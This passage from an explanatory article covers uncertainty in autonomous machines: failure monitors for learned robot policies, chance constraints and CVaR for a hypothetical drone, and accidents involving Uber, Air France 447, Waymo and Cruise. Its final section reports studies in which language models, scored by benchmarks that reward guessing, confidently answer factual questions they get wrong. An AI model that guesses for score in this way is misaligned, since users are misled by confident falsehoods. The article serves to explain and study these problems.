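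The drone's own behaviour can cause the change. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a conformal bound is valid only for the control policy that produced the calibration data. The paper adds an allowance for how much a new policy can change the errors. If engineers respond to a wide bound by making the drone approach more slowly or from a different angle, its camera records different images, so they have to calculate such an allowance or fly the 999 landings again.

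## Detecting that a learned robot policy is about to fail

The drone's camera network estimates a position, so engineers can compare that estimate with the true position. Networks that output movements now control many robot arms, and a movement often has no single correct value. A vision-language-action policy is a large learned model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the cup in the box", into robot movements. It outputs a short plan, which might cover 16 steps. Each step is typically seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the steps before the policy makes a new plan from new images.

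These policies still fail often. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a recent policy, π0.5, separately for three tasks on a real robot. It folded cloth in 60% of attempts, stacked plates in 75% and picked up cubes in 50%. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that robots in everyday spaces need reliability as well as demonstrated capability. A monitor can improve reliability by raising an alarm early enough for the robot to stop, or ask a person for help, before it drops a plate.

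### Why the policy's uncertainty is hard to read

Many current policies build a plan by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. The same images therefore lead to a different plan each time, and no plan comes with a probability. The spread of several such plans fails as a measure of uncertainty when more than one movement is right. Suppose a learned policy steers the invented drone around a pole. Five of ten sampled plans pass it 1 m to the left and five pass it 1 m to the right. The standard deviation is 1 m, although every plan is safe. If the ten plans are spread evenly between those two positions, some hit the pole, yet the standard deviation is only 0.64 m.

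*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) instead uses entropy in its monitor, FIPER. FIPER sorts the sampled movements into bins and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in each bin. With bins 20 cm wide, the drone's two tight groups have an entropy of 0.69 and the even spread has 2.30, so the dangerous case now scores higher.

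How often plans split like this depends on the task. In simulated pick-and-place tests in *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), an arm succeeded 66% of the time when it carried out the average of ten plans and 56% of the time when it carried out a single plan. Averaging would probably have lowered the success rate if the plans had regularly gone opposite ways around an obstacle.

Some policies generate movements as a sequence of tokens, as language models generate text, and these do output probabilities. *SAFE* (2025) tested whether these probabilities can be used to detect failures. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores derived from the token probabilities had average ROC-AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62.

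Errors also build up during a task. The policy learned by imitating human demonstrations, few of which showed a tilted cup. If the gripper closes a centimetre off centre and tilts the cup, the next movement is therefore likely to be worse. Because a run can fail through many small errors, most monitors add up or average their scores over time.

### Erratic plans and steady mistakes

Much of the recent work builds on Sentinel, a monitor presented in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Sentinel is designed around two ways a policy can fail. The policy can behave erratically, for instance by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, or it can steadily do the wrong thing.

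Sentinel detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. If a plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out eight before planning again, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time, measures how much each batch differs from the previous one over the shared steps, and adds up the differences during the run. Comparing whole batches avoids a false alarm when one sampled plan happens to go left and the next right.

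A policy can pass this test while putting an object in the wrong place, because its plans still agree with one another. This is a confident error, like the altimeter reading on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. To catch such errors, Sentinel sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled in front of a shelf but too slow when it is about to hit the shelf.

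In tests in simulation and on real robots, the two parts together detected more than 97% of failures, and 18% more than either part alone. Sentinel needs only a set of successful runs and a description of the task.

### Signals from inside the policy

Other monitors use the policy's internal representation, the numbers its network computes to turn images into movements. FIPER trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on representations from successful runs. The trained network does this well in familiar situations and poorly in unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a situation is. SentryVLA compares the current representation with those from normal runs, using a distance detector like the ones for unfamiliar camera images. Both methods work without data from failed runs.

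However, a policy can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) added unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan to the background of a real robot's tasks and also changed simulated scenes. Two novelty detectors raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. FIPER reduces such false alarms by requiring high entropy in the plans as well as an unfamiliar input.

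Römer and colleagues (2026) propose a different signal, the disagreement between two copies of a policy given the same additional training but with the data in a different order. This monitor raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, was 0.72. If both figures cover the same runs, it detected about 63% of failures. Using two copies made each planning step take 1.5 times as long. On the real robot, using four copies raised the balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78 but made planning take 2.5 times as long.

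*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) avoids the extra training by making small random changes to the policy's weights. The method compares the original policy's plan with those of four altered copies. All start from the same random numbers, so any disagreement comes from the weights. In 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered objects or changed surroundings, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 0.76.

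The changes must be the right size. On a real arm, tripling them from the best setting lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the setting using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so their method used failures for tuning, although it needs none for training.

Classifiers are trained on failed runs as well as successful ones. *SAFE* trains a small network on the policy's internal representations. On simulated tasks unseen in training, its better version averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.78, and it adds less than a millisecond to each planning step. But its training labels apply to whole runs, so the good movements before a robot drops a cup are also labelled as failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains its classifier to score the most suspicious moment of a failed run higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful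 one. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 in simulation and took a millisecond per step. A vision-language model monitoring the same task took 2.3 seconds and scored 0.71.

All these methods score the present situation or the plan. ReAP also predicts the plan's consequences. It trains a classifier on camera images from successful and failed runs, then trains a second network to predict how the classifier's summary of the image will change if the robot carries out the plan. It can therefore raise an alarm before the robot moves. When Liu and colleagues replaced the plans with plans from other runs of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, which confirms that it was using the plan. The prediction added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. In the same test, FIPER and Sentinel's consistency check each took about 224 milliseconds, including the policy's computation,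 because they sample many plans.

### False alarms over a whole task

A monitor that checks the robot at every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm in 1% of steps and a task takes 200 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a successful run is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

so the robot would stop needlessly in 87% of the tasks it was about to complete. To keep this to 1% of tasks, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one step in 20,000.

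In practice, the scene changes little from one step to the next, so steps are not independent and false alarms tend to come in bursts. If every burst filled a whole run, only 1% of runs would have a false alarm. Engineers can't easily calculate where a given robot falls between these extremes, so they set the threshold for the whole task. Lee and Har take the highest score from each successful run and apply conformal prediction to these maxima. Sentinel, FIPER and SAFE also limit false alarms per run.

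Each run then counts as one data point, and runs on a real robot are slow to collect. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per task takes at least 99 successful runs, by the same arithmetic as the drone's 999 landings. Lee and Har had 20 successful runs for their real robot and aimed for a 5% rate, so their threshold was the highest of the 20 scores. The 2026 study by Römer and colleagues used ten runs per real task, and the lowest rate conformal prediction can guarantee with ten is one in 11, or about 9%.

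The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, which is when a monitor matters most. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a *SAFE*-type detector on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used for training and setting the threshold raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected.

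Raising an alarm on every run would have produced F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.77. This comparison slightly understates the detectors' performance, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly raise no alarm, and Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged over a wide range of thresholds. Still, for the first policy, the improved detector was far from reliable enough for an operator to depend on.

False alarms will become harder to tolerate as policies improve. Suppose a policy fails at one task in 100, and its monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 tasks, the monitor would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 86% of its alarms would be false. Most published tests do not show this problem because a quarter to half of their runs fail.

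### Results on real robots

The table shows balanced accuracy on real arms. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0.5.

| Study | Task | Signal | Failed runs needed? | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | folding cloth | current image and predicted consequences | yes | 0.71 |
| Liu and colleagues | stacking plates | current image and predicted consequences | yes | 0.90 |
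| Liu and colleagues | picking up cubes | current image and predicted consequences | yes | 0.80 |
| Lee and Har | putting an unfamiliar cup in a box | altered weights | for tuning | 0.83 |
| Lee and Har | putting an unfamiliar cup in a box | novelty | no | 0.91 |
| Römer and colleagues (2026) | bowls and a drawer | two copies of the policy | no | 0.73 |
| Park and colleagues | cube tasks absent from training | classifier | yes | 0.91 |
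| Park and colleagues | kitchen tasks absent from training | classifier | yes | 0.97 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the studies used different tasks and thresholds. Park and colleagues averaged over settings that allow false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful runs, while Lee and Har aimed for 5%. The samples are also small. Lee and Har tested on 30 successful runs and 20 failed ones, so each missed failure lowered balanced accuracy by 0.025.

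Comparisons on the same runs are more informative, and they suggest that the task matters at least as much as the monitor. FIPER was the most accurate method in its developers' own tests. On Liu and colleagues' recordings, it matched ReAP on cube picking, with both scoring 0.80, but scored 0.51 on cloth folding. Lyu and colleagues found an even larger gap between two sets of simulated tasks. On unfamiliar tasks that vary the object, SentryVLA's novelty score had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 and *SAFE* had 0.93. On tasks that vary the spatial arrangement, they had 0.58 and 0.51, little better than chance (0.5).

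Warning times are harder to interpret. On the real arm, Lee and Har's alarm came on average 51% of the way through the failed runs it detected, and the novelty detector, which was more accurate, raised its alarm at 60%. A run counted as failed if the robot had not finished after 35 plans, so 51% of a full-length run is about the 18th plan. The robot could drop the cup well before or well after that point. In two real-robot examples from *SAFE*, the alarm came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Early alarms are also easy to produce by sacrificing accuracy. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, the fastest monitor raised its alarm on average 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53.

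### From an alarm to a recovery

Few of these experiments tested whether an alarm helps. Liu and colleagues recorded alarms on a running robot without acting on them, and Lee and Har calculated theirs afterwards from stored data. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but it doesn't show what happens when a robot stops halfway through pouring or lifting.

SentryVLA is an exception. It tested a UR5 arm on tasks at the edge of its workspace, where the unmonitored policy triggered the arm's built-in protective stop in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the arm halted early in 16 trials and reached the protective stop in the other four. Halting early is better for the arm, but every trial still ended with a stopped robot and an unfinished task. Because every unmonitored trial failed, the trials could not show whether the monitor also halts the arm needlessly, and a monitor that always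 stopped the robot would have halted it early in all 20.

The same monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on 240 ordinary runs of six tasks, half of them failures. This is better evidence that it can distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that resemble normal operation. One of Lee and Har's simulated failures shows how a failure can look normal. The arm picked up a bowl correctly, then put it down where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. In that case, disagreement between the altered copies did trigger an alarm before the task failed.

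Nearly all the evidence comes from single robot arms handling cups, bowls and cubes in laboratories, and the experimenters decided what counted as a failure. Lee and Har counted a run as a failure if the cup did not reach the box in time or someone stopped the run for safety. An arm that struck a bystander's hand and still delivered the cup would count as a success unless someone intervened. Monitors that learn from such labels, or from successful runs alone, could classify the blow as normal. Researchers also can't collect injuries as training examples the way *SAFE* collected 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. Preventing injury therefore requires separate protection, such as limits on force and speed or a safety filter that blocks dangerous movements whether or not the task is going well.

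## Choosing an action when the estimate is uncertain

A machine with an uncertain estimate has options besides continuing as planned or abandoning its task. The table lists five responses for the hypothetical drone, from least to most disruptive.

| Response | What the drone does | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | passes a tree at 4 m instead of 2 m | a second or two |
| Slow down | descends at 0.5 metres per second instead of 2 | 15 seconds |
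| Gather information | hovers and photographs the pad again | half a minute |
| Ask a person | hovers while a remote operator looks at the picture | a minute, and the operator's time |
| Fall back | climbs away | several minutes and a second approach |

A response that causes little disruption, such as slowing down, can be the wrong one. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and it drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down makes a collision less severe, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still go out of control. Waymo's recall filing, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the incident. As an interim fix, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk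 of flooding.

### A limit on the chance of missing

A chance constraint allows an action only if the probability of a bad outcome stays below a set limit. For the drone, the constraint might be

P(|*X*| > 1.0 m) ≤ 0.001

where *X* is the drone's distance from the pad's centre at touchdown, measured along one line. The limit of 0.001 comes from the earlier assumption that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an abort.

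Suppose a crosswind is pushing the drone off course. The software predicts that it will land 0.4 m from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The edge of the safe area is 0.6 m beyond that point, which is three standard deviations. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance of landing beyond the edge is 0.00135, so the drone must not land. It hovers and takes more images. If these also indicate 0.4 m and their errors are independent of the first ones, the standard deviation might fall to 0.15 m. The edge is then four standard deviations away, the chance of landing beyond it is 0.00003, and the drone may land.

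The constraint requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the drone may land only when the predicted offset is at most 0.38 m. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.15 m raises that limit to 0.54 m. If predicted offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, this reduction lowers the share of landings the drone turns away from, from 13% to 3%.

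All of this depends on the stated deviation being right. If the true deviation after the second look is 0.3 m, the edge is only two standard deviations away and the chance of missing is 2.3%, about 700 times what the software calculated. This could happen if snow caused the same error in the camera network's estimate both times. Doubling the deviation has such a large effect because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly, so an overconfident deviation matters more when the limit is stricter. If the edge were one standard deviation away instead of four, the same mistake would only double the risk, from 16% to 31%.

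If the drone passes 20 trees on a flight and the probability of hitting at least one of them must not exceed 0.001, the planner can allow 0.00005 for each tree, because the chance of hitting at least one is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. The margin for each tree is then 3.89 standard deviations, up from 3.09 for a single tree. A better planner allows more of the risk in narrow gaps and less in open stretches, where the drone can easily keep more distance.

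### Planning for the worst few per cent

A chance constraint treats a landing 10 cm outside the safe area the same as one 10 m outside it, in the road. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of the loss by averaging it over the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%.

Suppose a detour always costs the drone's operator $10. The direct route costs nothing on 99% of flights but causes $500 of damage on the other 1%. The direct route is cheaper on average, at $5. It also satisfies a chance constraint that allows damage on up to 5% of flights. But its worst 5% of flights consist of the 1% that cost $500 and 4% that cost nothing, so their average cost, which is the CVaR at 5%, is $100. A planner that minimises this CVaR takes the detour, because the detour's is only $10.

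Planners usually calculate CVaR with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = min over *t* of [ *t* + E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] / α ]

Here *L* is the loss, α is the share of worst outcomes, E is the average and *t* is a trial threshold. For the direct route, the minimum is at *t* = 0, which gives 5/0.05 = 100. The formula lets a planner search for the best route and threshold together, without first working out which outcomes are the worst.

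For the drone's offset of 0.4 m and deviation of 0.2 m, the worst 5% of landings average 0.81 m from the centre, and the worst 0.1% average 1.07 m. Designers must therefore choose the percentage as well as the measure. Cooke and colleagues point out that this choice determines whether a self-driving car behaves cautiously or aggressively when uncertain.

CVaR depends on the tail of the distribution, where engineers have the least data. With 1,000 recorded landings, the average over the worst 1% uses only ten. A single landing on a snow-covered pad may dominate that average, and if none of the ten was on snow, the average doesn't account for snow.

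### Deciding whether to look again

A chance constraint can rule out landing, but it doesn't tell the drone whether to climb away or take a second look. To compare these, the software has to plan over beliefs, where a belief is a set of probabilities for the situations the drone might be in. The lowest expected loss *V* that is achievable from a belief *b* is

*V*(*b*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*b*, *a*) + Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′) ]

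For each action *a*, the software adds the immediate expected loss *C* to the expected future loss. It calculates the future loss by going through every observation *o* that could follow and, for each one, updating the belief to *b*′ and choosing the best action from there.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the camera network has mistaken the edge of the snow for the edge of the pad, in which case landing means a crash. Let an abort cost 1 and a crash 1,000. Landing now has an expected loss of 5, so the drone should not land. A second look costs 0.1, catches 90% of such mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of correct detections. It gives the all-clear 94.6% of the time, and the chance of a mistake is then only 0.05%, so the drone can land. Otherwise it climbs. The total expected loss is

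0.1 + 0.946 × 0.53 + 0.054 × 1 = 0.65

which is lower than the loss of 1 from climbing at once.

If the second photograph would mislead the network exactly as the first did, an all-clear from it provides no information. The drone should climb either way, and taking the second photograph first only raises the loss to 1.1. A photograph from another angle, or a reading from a different kind of sensor, is therefore more useful than a repeat of the first photograph.

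The calculation becomes unmanageable if the drone has many decisions to make. With three actions and two possible observations in each cycle, fifty cycles could produce 6⁵⁰ sequences, or about 8 × 10³⁸. Practical planners therefore look only a few steps ahead, sample some of the possibilities or simplify the belief. Cooke and colleagues accept that any such machine has to make simplifying assumptions. They also describe the underlying conflict between spending time learning about the world and spending it on the task.

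Better uncertainty estimates don't always lead to different actions. *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024) compared two systems for predicting traffic and planning a car's path on a large set of real driving data. One made measurably better predictions, but the two planned similar paths. That may be because most driving leaves room to spare. Similarly, if the drone's predicted offset were zero, it would land whether the standard deviation was 0.15 m or 0.3 m. An average over ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence about the rare cases in which the uncertainty estimate determines the action.

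### Robots that ask for help

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. More photographs won't reveal which bowl the person meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for such cases. A language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and gives each option a probability. The robot then uses conformal prediction to select the plausible options.

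Suppose engineers have 99 practice scenes with known correct answers and want the correct option to stay on the robot's list at least 90% of the time. For each scene, they subtract the model's probability for the correct option from 1. They then sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, both stay on the list and the robot asks for help. If only one option stays, the robot goes ahead with it. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the lowest probability the model gives the correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

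Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones and that the person answers correctly. It also permits confident errors, because in up to 10% of tasks the correct option may be missing and the only option left may be wrong.

Later work tries to have robots ask fewer questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the language model similar past cases, with explanations of which choice was safe and why, so that it is less often unsure about things it could have worked out. In *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a robot that must answer a question about a building keeps exploring until only one answer remains plausible.

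All these robots can safely wait for an answer, but a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in the second it takes a person to look up.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator on board, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

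Every time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The constant relabelling was evidence of uncertainty, but the software acted on each new label as if it were reliable. It didn't need the right label to predict where she was going, because her successive positions led across the road and into the car's path.

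At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even within the software's limits on braking. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause so that the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, before a false alarm caused violent braking. But the pause began without any alert to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. When the pause ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

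Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months while the cars were driving themselves. But it treated full braking and no braking as the only options. Slowing down as soon as a car detected an object with an uncertain path would have added a few seconds to the journey and made a later stop much shorter.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes and to brake even if a collision is unavoidable.

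### Air France 447

Unlike the software in Tempe, which gave the operator almost no warning, the automation on Air France flight 447 promptly detected its problem and handed over to the crew, but the aircraft still crashed. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. It had three probes, but the same icing conditions can block all three. The flight computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control. They also switched to a simpler mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

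According to the final report by the French investigators, BEA, the captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed by about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings became valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

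The stall warning may have confused the pilots further. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped in the middle of the stall. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Handing control to a person works best when the person understands the problem and has time to solve it. This crew had to take over an aircraft that was difficult to fly while working out why the automation had disconnected. A designer who relies on a handover should therefore consider what the machine can safely keep doing in the meantime, such as holding the last good pitch and thrust.

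### Waymo on California's freeways

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible reasons, which may both apply: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better camera could help with the first fault, but the second is a fault in choosing an action and would remain even if the car's position estimate were exact.

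Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better and to give them more weight. The cars also began slowing down when they detected they might be in one, and remote staff could do more to help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesperson called the repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous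 vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He told KQED that the entries had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo's good crash record covers all its driverless miles, so it provides little evidence about the risk to road workers in construction zones. The DMV again responded by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo may keep driving on city streets, but it must show that its corrections work before it can return to freeways.

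### The cost of too much caution

A planner that allows for every uncertainty can end up unable to act. Trautman and Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010, for robots moving through crowds. If a robot's uncertainty about a pedestrian's walking speed is 0.3 metres per second, its uncertainty about her position grows to 1.5 metres after five seconds. A margin of 3.09 standard deviations is then 4.6 metres on either side of her, which leaves no path in a busy corridor. They proposed modelling how people also make room for the robot, which reduces the uncertainty.

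In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) measured how much caution reduced performance in simulated robot tasks, including one where a small car had to press the correct button while avoiding obstacles. They combined reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, with a safety critic, a network that predicts how many safety violations an action will lead to. Their method raises this prediction mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted danger is above average.

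| Method | Reward | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Critic that is pessimistic everywhere | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Critic that is pessimistic where uncertain | 7.69 | 6.32 |

The ordinary critic cut violations by 61% but also reduced the car's reward by two-thirds, while the new method cut violations by 39% without reducing the reward. However, the permitted violation score in this task was 5, and only the ordinary critic stayed below it. For a real robot with a firm safety limit, the ordinary critic would be the only acceptable option of the four, even though its car completed less of the task.

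The results differ between tasks. On a simulated robot arm, the new method raised the reward from the ordinary critic's 1.98 to 3.92, with practically the same violation score. Applying caution mainly where the critic is uncertain can therefore recover some of the reward lost to caution, but only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the critic is confidently wrong about a danger, the method applies the least caution where it is most needed.

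### A fallback can cause an accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision.

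Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a busy road but dangerous when a person is under the car. The choice between pulling over and staying put depended on the car's perception of the collision, so a perception error could make the fallback dangerous. Engineers should therefore include the fallback among the functions in the hazard analysis and ask, as they would for an altimeter, what happens if it fails and what happens if it starts when it should not.

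Designers also need to consider how often the fallback will run. With a deviation of 0.2 m, the invented drone climbed away from 13% of its landings. If one climb in 2,000 ends in a crash, climbing causes about 6.5 crashes per 100,000 landings. If one in 100 does, climbing causes 130, more than the limit of 100 that the chance constraint allowed for the landing itself. A more cautious trigger makes the drone use its fallback more often, so the fallback has to be more reliable.

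The condition that triggers a fallback can also make the fallback more dangerous. For example, a drone may abort its landing and climb when its camera can't see the pad. A storm that hides the pad also brings gusts that make climbing harder, and it could send every drone in a city back into the air at once, in the same airspace and with low batteries. A test of one drone in calm weather would reveal neither problem, so engineers have to test the climb in the conditions that would trigger it.

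## What physical consequences correct and training scores do not

Makers of aircraft and robots accept the cost of extra sensors, wide margins and frequent aborts. One explanation is that physical consequences force them to, whereas developers of an AI model can tolerate confident errors that lower its training score by only a few points. The strongest version of this claim rests on four mechanisms. Sensors measure the result of every action, so if a command moves a drone the wrong way, the next image shows it a tenth of a second later. A crash is far worse than an abort, so a guess that is usually right may still be too risky to act on. After an accident, investigators look for the cause and regulators can make the remedy compulsory, as EASA did within a month of the JetBlue A320's pitch-down. Finally, a maker whose machine injures someone may have to pay compensation.

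None of this applies when a language model answers a quiz question in training. The score depends only on the answer key. A wrong answer typically earns the same zero as "I don't know", and nobody investigates the error.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and −*k* points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

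*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Penalty *k* | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess, even if its chance of being right is one in a million. The last row is the drone's landing rule in another form. If the penalty is 0 for a safe landing, 1 for an abort and 1,000 for a crash, then compared with an abort, a safe landing is 1 better and a crash is 999 worse.

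The penalty for an error determines how a system should act on its confidence, not how accurate that confidence is. A model could perfectly estimate its chance of being right and still answer every question, because its training never rewarded it for declining to answer.

### What language model benchmarks reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring helps to explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. This penalises misplaced confidence and tends to produce fairly well-calibrated models. If a person's birthday never appears in the documents, a calibrated model may give all 365 dates the same probability, but when it writes a sentence, it picks one date and states it as fact. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in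 the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models by their benchmark scores. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below an answer with factual errors. They write that language models are always taking an exam and don't go through the "school of hard knocks", where people learn to admit uncertainty.

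Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how much scoring matters. They tested two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The last column is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

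o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. When told that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. Fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right.

The same study gave four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scoring rules for abstentions and errors. They abstained more often as the relative penalty for errors rose. Even so, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A simple remedy is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers are inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty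 of 1, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

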